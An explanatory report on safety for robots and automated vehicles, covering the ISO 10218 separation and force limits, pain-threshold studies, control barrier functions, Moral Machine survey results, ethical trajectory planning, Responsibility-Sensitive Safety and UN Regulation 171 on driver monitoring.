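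Other researchers want to move further from rule following. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that yes-or-no questions about rules do not show whether a model understands a hazard. Their benchmark, from November 2026, has 1,092 tasks about a single moment and 540 about a sequence of actions. Testing sequences fills a gap, because a robot can take several harmless steps and end up blocking a fire door. *From bits to atoms* (October 2026), a survey of safety research, concludes that robots in specialised workplaces need knowledge of the particular setting as well as general common sense. For example, a hospital robot's model may know that people on crutches are unsteady without knowing that the patients on its ward have just had eye surgery.

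### Who should choose the rules

Engineers often say that choosing the rules is not their job. Winfield wanted ethicists to do it. Sermanet and colleagues reject a universal constitution because laws, cultures and workplaces differ. They point out that a factory operator might want robots to freeze whenever someone is near, while a hospital needs robots that can work around people. They also want people to review and edit any generated text before a robot uses it.

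Leaving the choice to the customer is a problem because the hospital benefits from faster deliveries while the patient on crutches bears the risk. An ethicist could speak for her, but may not know that she has trouble turning round, or that a robot behind her frightens her more than one in front.

Two standards are meant to make designers consider such questions early. BS 8611, which the British standards body BSI first published in 2016, is a guide to the ethical design and use of robots. It extends ordinary safety assessment from physical hazards to ethical ones, such as deception, loss of privacy and excessive reliance on a machine. Designers identify these hazards, assess the risk each poses, and look for ways to reduce it. For the delivery robot, the hazards might include cameras that film patients in their nightclothes, which would not come up in a check for collision risks.

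IEEE 7000, which the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021, describes a process for the whole design. The design team studies where and how people will use the system, and consults the people it will affect about the values at stake. The team then ranks those values, turns them into requirements that engineers can build and test, and records its reasoning. For example, "respect for frail patients" might become a requirement that the robot approach from the front, at walking pace, with an audible signal.

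Neither standard limits how close a robot may come to a patient, and both are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. A company could complete every step, consult a few people likely to agree with it, and still choose the faster robot. But if it followed IEEE 7000, it would have a record of whom it consulted and why it ranked speed where it did, and the patient's lawyer could ask to see that record.

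## Limits on speed, distance and force when people and robots share a space

Standards for industrial robots aim to protect people nearby by setting measurable limits on the distance between person and robot, the robot's speed, and the force of any contact. ISO 10218 is the main standard for these robots. In 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that work near people, and in February 2025 it moved most of that text into a new edition of ISO 10218.

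These rules do not cover the delivery robot in the hospital corridor. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, excludes health care and any service robot that the public can reach. But its health care exclusion does not cover laboratory automation, so the standard can apply to a robot arm in the hospital laboratory that moves tubes of blood from the delivery cabinet to a rack while a technician works at the same bench.

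### Four ways of working together

ISO/TS 15066 describes four arrangements, which *Trends of Human-Robot Collaboration in Industry Contexts* summarises in plain terms. For the technician they would work like this:

- Monitored standstill: the arm stops when she enters its area, and the safety controls check that it stays still until she leaves.
- Hand guiding: she moves the arm by hand, and it goes only where she leads it.
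- Speed and separation monitoring: the arm slows down as she comes closer and stops before she can reach it.
- Power and force limiting: the arm may touch her while it is moving, but too gently to hurt her.

Only the last of these allows accidental contact with a moving robot. The technician and the arm can work in the same few centimetres of bench, but the arm has to move slowly. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that companies typically set the robot's speed for the worst collision possible at that workplace, so it stays slow even when nobody is nearby. Measuring how far away people are would let it speed up at those times.

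### What the 2025 edition changed

The new edition keeps hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting as types of collaboration, and moves monitored standstill to its general list of safety functions. It also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 2 that collaboration depends on the whole application, including the workpieces, the program and the surrounding machinery, so engineers can test and approve only an application as collaborative, rather than a robot by itself. ISO illustrates how workpieces matter with a small load that is harmful, such as a hot metal bolt, and a large one that is harmless, such as a box of paper tissues.

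The laboratory arm, for example, might be harmless with a plastic rack in its padded gripper, but at the same speed it could cut the technician badly if it were holding a cracked glass tube. Manufacturing Dive reports that the American standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, has made the same change. Sales brochures will no doubt keep using the word "cobot".

The old edition required the same level of reliability for nearly all safety controls. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the new one gives each safety function its own default level, from which a designer may depart after a more thorough risk assessment. The new edition also creates a class of very weak robots with lighter requirements. Every application must offer a "reduced speed" mode, limited to 250 millimetres per second. Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, a manufacturer's blog post, counts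 more than twenty required safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 text. Part 2 is now over 250 pages long, and IBF Solutions doubts that this will make designers' work easier.

### The separation distance

Speed and separation monitoring depends on one number, the protective separation distance. This is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. It has to be long enough for the robot to stop before the two meet, even if the person keeps walking towards it:

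*S*ₚ = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*.

Suppose the technician walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while it moves towards her at 1.0. The safety system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm takes another 0.3 to stop.

| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S*ₕ | Her movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| *S*ᵣ | The arm's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
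| *S*ₛ | The arm's movement while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| *C* | How far she can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects her | Given | 0.20 |
| *Z* | Errors in measuring her position and the arm's | Given | 0.10 |
| *S*ₚ | Total | | 1.19 |

The factor of one half in the third row comes from assuming that the arm slows at a constant rate, so its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) makes the same simplification.

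More than half of the total distance comes from the technician's walking. Systems that cannot measure how fast someone is approaching assume 1.6 metres per second by default, even if she is standing still with her back to the arm. A system that tracks her speed can therefore allow much smaller distances most of the time.

Engineers can also reverse the calculation to get a speed limit from the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If the arm always brakes equally hard, it may move towards the technician at up to 1.0 metres per second when she is 1.19 metres away, and at up to about half that speed when she is 0.8 metres away. It must have stopped by the time she is 0.46 metres away. Simpler systems divide the floor into zones. In *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), the robot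 runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when she enters the yellow zone, and stops when she enters the red zone.

The calculated distance is only reliable if the inputs are accurate. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for a modern arm with a top speed of 5 metres per second, excluding allowances for reach and for errors in locating the person. It assumes that the arm stops within 0.1 seconds and 50 millimetres. But steady braking from 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds takes 250 millimetres, so the arm would have to move much more slowly or need almost twice the distance.

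The formula ensures only that the arm has stopped by the time the technician reaches it. She can still walk into the stationary arm and bruise her elbow.

### Force limits

Where contact is allowed, the standard distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot hits a body part that is free to move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it traps a body part against something, such as a hand against a bench. The standard sets separate limits for force, which matters most when a broad surface such as the robot's arm hits someone, and for pressure, which matters most for edges and corners.

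To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the body part as a spring. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* has absorbed an energy of *F*²/2*k*, and the collision must not deliver more than that. This gives

*v* ≤ *F* / √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ,

and *m*ᵣ and *m*ₕ are the masses that the robot and the body part bring to the collision.

Suppose the limit for a brief knock on the hand is 280 newtons, about the weight of 28 kilograms. The hand has a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 0.6 kilograms, and the robot arm has an effective mass of 5 kilograms. The robot arm may then hit a free hand at up to 1.4 metres per second. A hand flat against the bench cannot move away, so *μ*, the reduced mass of the hand and arm, rises to the arm's full 5 kilograms. If the limit for trapping is half the limit for a knock, the permitted speed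 falls to 0.23 metres per second.

The arm is identical in both cases, and the sixfold difference comes from the bench. Moving the rack a few centimetres so that no hand fits underneath might do more for the technician than buying a gentler robot. (The formula covers only the energy of the moving arm. If the motors keep pushing after contact the force goes on rising, so the arm also has to detect the contact and stop.)

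### How firm the pain limits are

Under ISO/TS 15066, accidental contact must not go beyond the onset of pain, and *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* notes that the specification rules out even slight injuries. Pain is a convenient threshold because researchers can measure it without injuring anyone, by increasing the load until the volunteer reports pain.

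Earlier limits came from published literature and scattered laboratory tests, according to *Pain threshold map*, a project page from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. The insurers funded a more systematic study at the University of Mainz, which finished in 2014. DGUV reports that researchers pressed a motor-driven probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers, to find the force and pressure at which pain began. These measurements went into ISO/TS 15066.

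This is decent evidence for slow pressing on healthy adults, but weaker evidence for impacts, because the Mainz team did not subject volunteers to any. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that the specification's limits for impacts came from literature surveys. Later experiments have filled some of the gap. DGUV (2019) describes a series in which volunteers underwent both clamping and impacts of gradually increasing strength. It concludes that the data are now sufficient for verified limits for both kinds of contact at every body location in the specification.

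Experts have also disagreed about whether pain is the right criterion. KAN (2014), the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standards work, wanted limits based on the physical stress that causes the pain. Such limits would be less subjective, but a study KAN described found no physical quantity that would give useful limits for every part of the body and every kind of load. *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research* (Demaitre, 2016) reports that researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute in Magdeburg, who were hitting volunteers to find better limits, objected to using the onset of pain because it would restrict force and pressure too much. Their concern was reasonable as far as productivity goes, but a worker whom a robot bumps many times a shift might reasonably prefer the stricter limit.

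The structure of the 2025 edition fits this difference in certainty. It puts the separation formula in a normative annex, which anyone who claims to follow the standard has to apply, and the contact limits in an informative annex, which offers guidance.

### Control barrier functions

Separation monitoring sets a maximum speed, but a robot also needs a way to stay within it even when its planning software commands a higher speed. A control barrier function is a mathematical method for doing this. Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada presented it in roughly its present form in 2014, with adaptive cruise control as their example.

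The designer first chooses a quantity *h* that is positive or zero whenever the situation is safe. If the arm must stay at least *d*ₘᵢₙ from the technician and is currently at distance *d*, then *h* = *d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ. The method then requires that *h* never shrink faster than a rate proportional to its own size:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*,

where *γ* is a constant that the designer picks. If the technician stands still and the arm approaches at speed *v*, then *h* shrinks at the rate *v*, so the condition becomes

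*v* ≤ *γ*(*d* − *d*ₘᵢₙ).

With *γ* = 1 per second and a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, the arm may approach at 1.0 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, but only at 0.2 metres per second from 0.7 metres away. At 0.5 metres it may not approach at all. If it always moves as fast as the rule permits, its margin above the minimum distance shrinks from 1 metre to 37 centimetres after one second and 14 centimetres after two, and never reaches zero.

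A filter between the planner and the motors enforces the condition. Many times a second, it replaces the planner's command with the closest one that satisfies the inequality. Suppose the arm is 0.7 metres from the technician, and the planner commands it to move towards her at 0.8 metres per second and sideways at 0.3. The filter cuts the speed towards her to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. Arkin's ethical governor would have blocked the whole action and required another. The filter works the same way whether the command comes from a fixed program, a neural network or a person with a joystick, so engineers can prove limits on the robot's movement without understanding the planner.

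The proof establishes as a hard constraint that an arm starting at a safe distance stays at one. Like the proof about the consequence engine, it protects people only if the sensors are right. If a camera misses the technician's outstretched hand, the arm will still keep to its limit, but the limit will be wrong.

The proof also assumes that the arm can do what the filter commands. At 1.0 metres per second, following the limit requires the arm to decelerate at 1 metre per second squared if *γ* is 1, and at 5 if *γ* is 5. The arm in the separation example, which stops from that speed in 0.3 seconds, can decelerate at only about 3.3 metres per second squared. A designer who raises *γ* to get faster deliveries may therefore require more braking than the arm can provide, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Delays can also invalidate the guarantee unless the designer includes them in the model.

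The condition is even harder to meet when the person is moving. If the technician walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, the arm must back away at 0.6 metres per second. An arm bolted to a bench can retreat only a limited distance, and after that no command satisfies the condition. The designer then has to use a weaker one, such as that the arm be still by the time she reaches it, which is roughly what the ISO formula requires.

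### Robots and people that the limits fit badly

Nearly all these methods treat standing still as the safe state, but a humanoid robot has to keep balancing and may fall over if somebody cuts the power. If a rigid body 1.7 metres tall topples from upright, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, 28 times the reduced-speed limit. A real humanoid would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still hit anyone within its own height. If the stopping distance in the laboratory example were 1.7 metres instead of 0.15, the separation distance would grow from 1.19 to 2.74 metres, too far for a humanoid to be much use working alongside people.

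According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the existing ones do not cover this hazard. ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving about, the standard for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the one for personal care robots does not apply in industry. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, whether it has legs or wheels. In ZDNet Korea's February 2026 article *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, said that agreeing on a definition of "humanoid" was difficult. She said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and hoped to publish the standard around May 2028.

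In June 2026 the text was a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment. ISO limits it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so the finished standard will not cover humanoid robots in homes. Research does not fill this gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, while far fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity.

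Some care robots have to touch people to be useful. A robot that helps a patient out of a chair cannot stay 1.19 metres away from her, and it may have to hold her firmly because letting go could be worse. ISO 13482 covers such machines, and its 2014 edition names three types: mobile servants, physical assistants and carriers of people (ISO, 2014). A second edition was awaiting formal approval in June 2026. It covers service robots in personal and commercial use but still excludes medical applications, so a hospital would have to determine whether each of its robots has a medical use.

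The pain data fit the 2014 standard worst because it covers users of any age or ability, while the Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. An old woman with thin skin can bruise at a pressure that would not bother a metalworker, and a patient with nerve damage may be injured without feeling any pain.

ISO 10218 assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, so it doesn't address children. Children are shorter, so an arm that would hit an adult's hip may hit a child's face. If the technician's small son ran towards the arm at 3 metres per second, the separation distance would have to be 1.75 metres, and a system that assumed 1.6 metres per second would stop too late. A home robot needs different limits, but researchers are unlikely to get permission to measure children's pain thresholds with a motor-driven probe.

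### Accident records

Accident records point to a danger that speed and force limits only partly address. In a 2023 study, Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched federal records of workplace deaths and found 41 that involved robots between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83 percent of these deaths. In 78 percent of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often while the worker was maintaining it.

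Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to the US safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, which mostly resulted in amputated fingers and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly resulted in broken legs and feet.

Maintenance workers are often inside the fence, perhaps with some of the safety systems switched off, so even a correctly calculated separation distance may not protect them. They need a robot that cannot start while they are there. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has separate requirements for this, including interlocks against restarting and protection from unexpected start-up.

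These figures cannot show whether robots that share a workspace with people are safer than robots behind fences. Neither study could calculate accidents per hour that people spent near each kind of robot, and many of the deaths predate ISO/TS 15066. The injury reports also cover only serious cases, such as amputations and hospital admissions, so they would not include a technician whose arm hurt for an afternoon because the force limit was too high.

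## How automated vehicles weigh risks to different people

A robot arm can usually protect people by stopping, but a car at speed may be unable to stop in time. The best-known example is the crash dilemma. In one version, a driverless car's brakes fail as it nears a pedestrian crossing. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

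### The Moral Machine survey

This case comes from the Moral Machine, a website that went online in June 2016 and asked visitors what such a car should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session, each with drawings of two outcomes, and clicked on the one they preferred. Each outcome killed one group of up to five characters and spared another.

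The characters could be humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, and of high or low status. The dilemmas also varied the size of the groups, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save a group. These combinations let Awad and colleagues estimate the effect of each factor averaged over the others. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones. They also strongly preferred to spare humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. Their preferences for women, fit people and people of high status were weaker, and they only slightly preferred pedestrians over passengers.

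Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by how similar their answers were. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some French-influenced countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern respondents also strongly favoured sparing women and fit people, but had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets.

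Visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries, even with 39.6 million responses. A perfect sample would still show only what people prefer, not whether a car should act on it. In countries with greater economic inequality, for example, respondents favoured high-status characters more strongly. If a manufacturer programmed its cars to follow this preference, existing inequality would also affect who dies on the road.

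### From dilemmas to everyday risk

A common objection to such surveys is that crash dilemmas are rare and assume a certainty that no car has. Awad and colleagues accept that a car cannot realistically identify every character and predict every death with complete certainty. But they argue that nobody knows how often human drivers face such dilemmas, and that society should agree on an answer beforehand however rare they are. This is reasonable, but an agreed answer doesn't determine what a car should do when its software estimates a 60 percent chance that a shape is a child and cannot predict whether swerving would kill anyone.

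A better defence of the subject is that every choice of speed and sideways distance already divides risk between people. When a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road, moving half a metre towards the middle gives her more room but brings the car's passenger closer to oncoming traffic. A single pass will probably hurt nobody, but a fleet of cars running the same software may make that choice millions of times, and some of those passes will end in a crash. Awad and colleagues themselves point out that cars have to divide up risk even when harm is only possible.

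Engineers usually define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. If a car has a 2 percent chance of hitting the cyclist, and the harm would be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, her risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010. Real risks are far smaller, but numbers of this size make the comparison easier to follow:

| | Path A, closer to the cyclist | Path B, closer to oncoming traffic |
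|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Total risk | 0.011 | 0.012 |
| Greatest risk to one person | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Difference between the two people | 0.009 | 0.004 |

A car that minimises total risk takes path A, while a car that protects the worst-off person takes path B. Over a thousand such passes, path A would cause 11 units of harm, 10 of them to cyclists. Path B would cause 12 units, 4 of them to cyclists. Path A hurts fewer people, but path B seems fairer because A puts nearly all the danger on the cyclist, who, unlike the passenger, does not benefit from the trip.

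A selfish car, which weighs only the risk to its passenger, would also take path A. Buyers have some reason to want such a car, so manufacturers have a reason to build one. An observer could not tell from this choice alone whether a car was selfish.

Each principle also gives bad results in some cases. If a third path put a risk of 0.0079 on each person, protecting the worst-off would favour it over path B, although total risk would be almost a third higher. Considering only equality would favour a path that put a risk of 0.05 on both people, which is worse for everyone.

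### A planner that combines the principles

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined several principles in a working program, which they published in a journal in 2023. The program repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user.
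2. It sorts the paths by whether they meet basic requirements, including a maximum acceptable risk.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available group.
4. It takes the path with the lowest cost.

The program estimates the probability of a collision with a neural network that predicts where other road users are likely to move. It estimates harm from the speeds and masses of both parties, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact. If a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with her bicycle, the difference in mass means that the formula assigns about 94 percent of the change in speed to her and 6 percent to the car. The harm estimate does not use age, gender or other personal characteristics.

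The maximum acceptable risk works much like a ranked rule. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed this limit and staying behind her would not, the car stays behind. If every path exceeds the limit, the program selects a path based on risk alone, without regard to comfort or travel time. A person or institution still has to choose the limit. Regulators often compare automated cars with a competent and careful driver, but this does not determine who should bear the remaining risk.

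For paths within the limit, the program adds the costs of risk, comfort and travel time. With simplified letters, the cost of risk is

*J* = *w*₁*B* + *w*₂*E* + *w*₃*M* − *w*₁*R*,

where the *w*s are weights that people choose. *B* is the average risk per road user, *E* is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and *M* depends on the greatest harm that anyone could suffer. *R* reduces the weight of risks to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

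In the cyclist example, *B* is 0.0055 for path A and 0.006 for path B, while *E* is 0.009 and 0.004. With equal weights, the two terms add up to 0.0145 for path A and 0.010 for path B, so the program favours path B. The term *M* depends only on the size of the greatest possible harm, not its probability, so it would not change this result if that harm were the same on both paths. A harm of 0.5 would far outweigh risks of around 0.01, so the program raises it to a power. At the fifth power, 0.5 becomes about 0.03.

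The responsibility term is the most debatable. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage pedestrians from stepping in front of cars that they know will brake, and to give motorists some responsibility for the danger that heavy, fast vehicles bring to the road. But a program can hardly tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life, as they acknowledge. They also never let the reduction reach 100 percent, since the car would then stop caring whether it hit the person. (The preprint's formula prints *B* in place of *R*, and it averages *B* over all road users but not *R*. Unless *R* is averaged too, these two terms could reward the car for endangering someone at fault.)

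In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared the ethical planner with a selfish planner and a standard one that ignored risk. They examined the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both lowered risk for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner left the car's own risk at about the same level as the selfish planner did and greatly reduced risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, though these still bore more risk than the car did.

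The simulated crashes gave less clear support, because the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to errors in estimating risk. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility term. The results show that a planner can shift calculated risk away from cyclists, but they are weak evidence that it would prevent injuries on a real road.

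The tests weighted every principle equally only as an example. Geisslinger and colleagues think road users should agree on the weights, which may differ between countries. Other researchers start from people's reasons rather than from a single score. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) evaluates planned paths by how well they fit those reasons, much as the tracking condition for meaningful human control requires.

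### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which limits a car's behaviour without comparing risks to different people. They wanted rules that engineers could prove a car follows, because road tests alone would take too long. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. To show that a car was a thousand times safer, a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving and would have to start again whenever it changed the planning software.

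Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty of care into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, and it must take care where it cannot see well. It must also avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

For the rule about hitting cars from behind, RSS fixes a minimum distance by assuming the worst reasonable case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind accelerates until it responds, then brakes relatively gently. The distance is

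*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *ρa*)²/2*b* − *v*₂²/2*c*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during it, *b* is the least braking it must then apply, and *c* is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The response time is 0.5 seconds. In metres per second squared, the acceleration is 2 and the braking rates are 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car.

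| What the term covers | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before it responds | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.3 |
| Rear car's braking from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 |
| Front car's braking, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 |
| Minimum distance | | 40.4 |

The distance depends heavily on these assumptions. If the rear car could guarantee braking at 6 instead of 4, the distance would fall to 22 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, it would rise to 65 metres, and busy roads would carry much less traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to help set the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS's line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

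When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond within the time allowed and then brake at the required rate until the gap is safe again. If the rear car always does this and the front car stays within the assumed limits, the rear car never hits the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm this for movement along the lane.

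RSS also assigns blame for an accident to any road user that failed to make the required response. If everyone responded properly, there would be no collisions, so most accidents have at least one responsible party. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear when a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle and the car behind it cannot swerve and crashes. The second car was entitled to assume that the first would leave room to brake, and the first was not in the collision.

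The main gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is that it has no method for choosing among the actions its rules permit. If two paths are both acceptable, RSS gives no reason to prefer either, because it does not measure the risk to each person.

A car can also harm someone without being to blame under RSS. In one of the Mobileye team's examples, a pedestrian waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may drive past at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", and it is not responsible if she steps out too late for it to stop. A careful driver might slow down if the pedestrian were a small child or seemed drunk. RSS permits slowing down in this example but doesn't require it.

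The proofs about following distance, like those about robots, depend on accurate sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors in a separate part of their model, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) lists later extensions that address uncertain perception and ways to reduce risk earlier. A manufacturer could use RSS as a hard constraint and let a planner like the one from Munich choose among the paths that RSS allows.

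### What official bodies have decided

Germany was the first country to publish ethical guidelines for these choices. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) set out 20 rules, and the government adopted a plan to implement them that August. A former constitutional judge led the commission, which included lawyers, scientists and representatives of industry and the churches, according to *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

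The German rules put human life before animals and property. When an accident is unavoidable, they forbid distinguishing between people by personal features, which iMOVE Australia, a transport research centre, lists as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. This conflicts with the strong preference for sparing the young among respondents to the Moral Machine survey. Awad and colleagues do not think that governments must follow the survey, but warn that governments will have to explain themselves when a car kills a child. They read the German rules as leaving open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

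A European Commission expert group moved the discussion further from dilemmas by treating them as extreme cases of risk management (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The group's reason is that it is hard to say when ordinary driving turns into a dilemma. It considers a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car followed the group's ethical and legal principles throughout the events leading to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. For example, if a car sped towards a crossing, a fair choice in the last second would not make its behaviour acceptable.

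They also recommend correcting existing inequalities on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 2 percent of the hours people spend on the road but 8 percent of deaths, and cars cause many of those deaths. Regulators could then require automated cars to slow down near cyclists or give them more room, even if other road users got less room, provided the total harm to those others did not rise above its present level. Path B could meet this condition if automation had already made passengers safer than they are today, because the cars could give up some of that added safety to protect cyclists.

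Bonnefon and colleagues would let cars slow down and leave more space around young children because children move less predictably. This advice is compatible with the German ban because it does not involve hitting an adult on the grounds that a child's life is worth more. The recommendations are independent advice, not law, and leave regulators and manufacturers to set the actual weights.

China issued ethical guidelines for developing automated driving on 23 July 2025. They cover systems from Level 0 to Level 5 and distinguish driver assistance from automated driving, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology released Guidelines on Ethics for Driving Automation*. *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) reports that the ethical requirements differ by type of system. *New guidelines pave the way for ethical automated driving* (Li, 2025)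 reports that the systems must put human life first, both inside and outside the vehicle, and actively try to minimise harm when an accident is unavoidable. Taken literally, minimising harm would favour path A in the cyclist example, but a manufacturer that wanted to protect people both inside and outside the car could reasonably choose path B.

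## The law on cars whose driver must supervise

A car with driver assistance steers and controls its own speed, but the person behind the wheel is still legally driving it. If the car runs a red light, the driver has committed the offence. Regulation therefore focuses on keeping the driver watching the road and correctly informed about what the car cannot do.

In Europe and many other countries, an authority must certify a car model, a step called type approval, before the manufacturer may sell it. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), contains the main rules for driver assistance that both steers and controls speed (SAE Level 2). It took effect in September 2024.

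### What the car must do while she drives

The system has to be off each time the driver starts the car. It may become active only if she is seated with her belt fastened and the car can monitor her attention. The car must also have automatic emergency braking, and the assistance system may not suppress it. Uber's software did suppress it in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The driver can override the steering at any time, and doing so takes no more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of five kilograms.

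While the system is active, the car monitors both her hands and her eyes. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. If she looks away and does not look back, these are the longest delays that the regulation allows at speeds above 10 kilometres per hour:

| Time since she looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Display a request to look at the road, usually with a sound or vibration | 181 metres |
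| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more intensely | 289 metres |
| 13 seconds | Instruct her to take over at once | 469 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begin to bring itself to a stop | 650 metres |

The sequence for hands is slower. The first request comes within 5 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, or within 10 if the car can confirm that her eyes are on the road. A stronger request follows within another 10 seconds, and the car begins to stop at most 10 seconds after that.

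If the car can propose or start lane changes itself, it must also be able to move to a slower lane or an emergency lane before it stops on a motorway. After more than one of these stops in a trip, the driver cannot use the system again until she restarts the car.

These limits would work better against a habit of looking away for long periods than against a single badly timed glance. The operator in Tempe once looked down for 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car under these rules to begin stopping. But just before the crash she looked down for only about five seconds, so the first request might have come as she was already looking up. In January 2024, while governments were still negotiating the regulation, Mütze (2024) argued for a shorter time limit in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*.

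UNECE also concedes that monitoring systems cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

Two other rules later became important for Tesla. The system must not let the driver set a default margin above the speed limit, such as "always 10 percent over". Manufacturers must not describe the system to consumers in a way that misleads them about its capabilities or level of automation. According to the regulation's introduction, they also should not market it with terms that national authorities have judged misleading.

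### Manoeuvres that the car starts by itself

The regulation distinguishes manoeuvres, such as lane changes, by who starts them. The driver may command a manoeuvre, or the car may propose one and wait for her to confirm it. In both cases she is in the loop. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car notifies her and then acts unless she intervenes, so she is on the loop.

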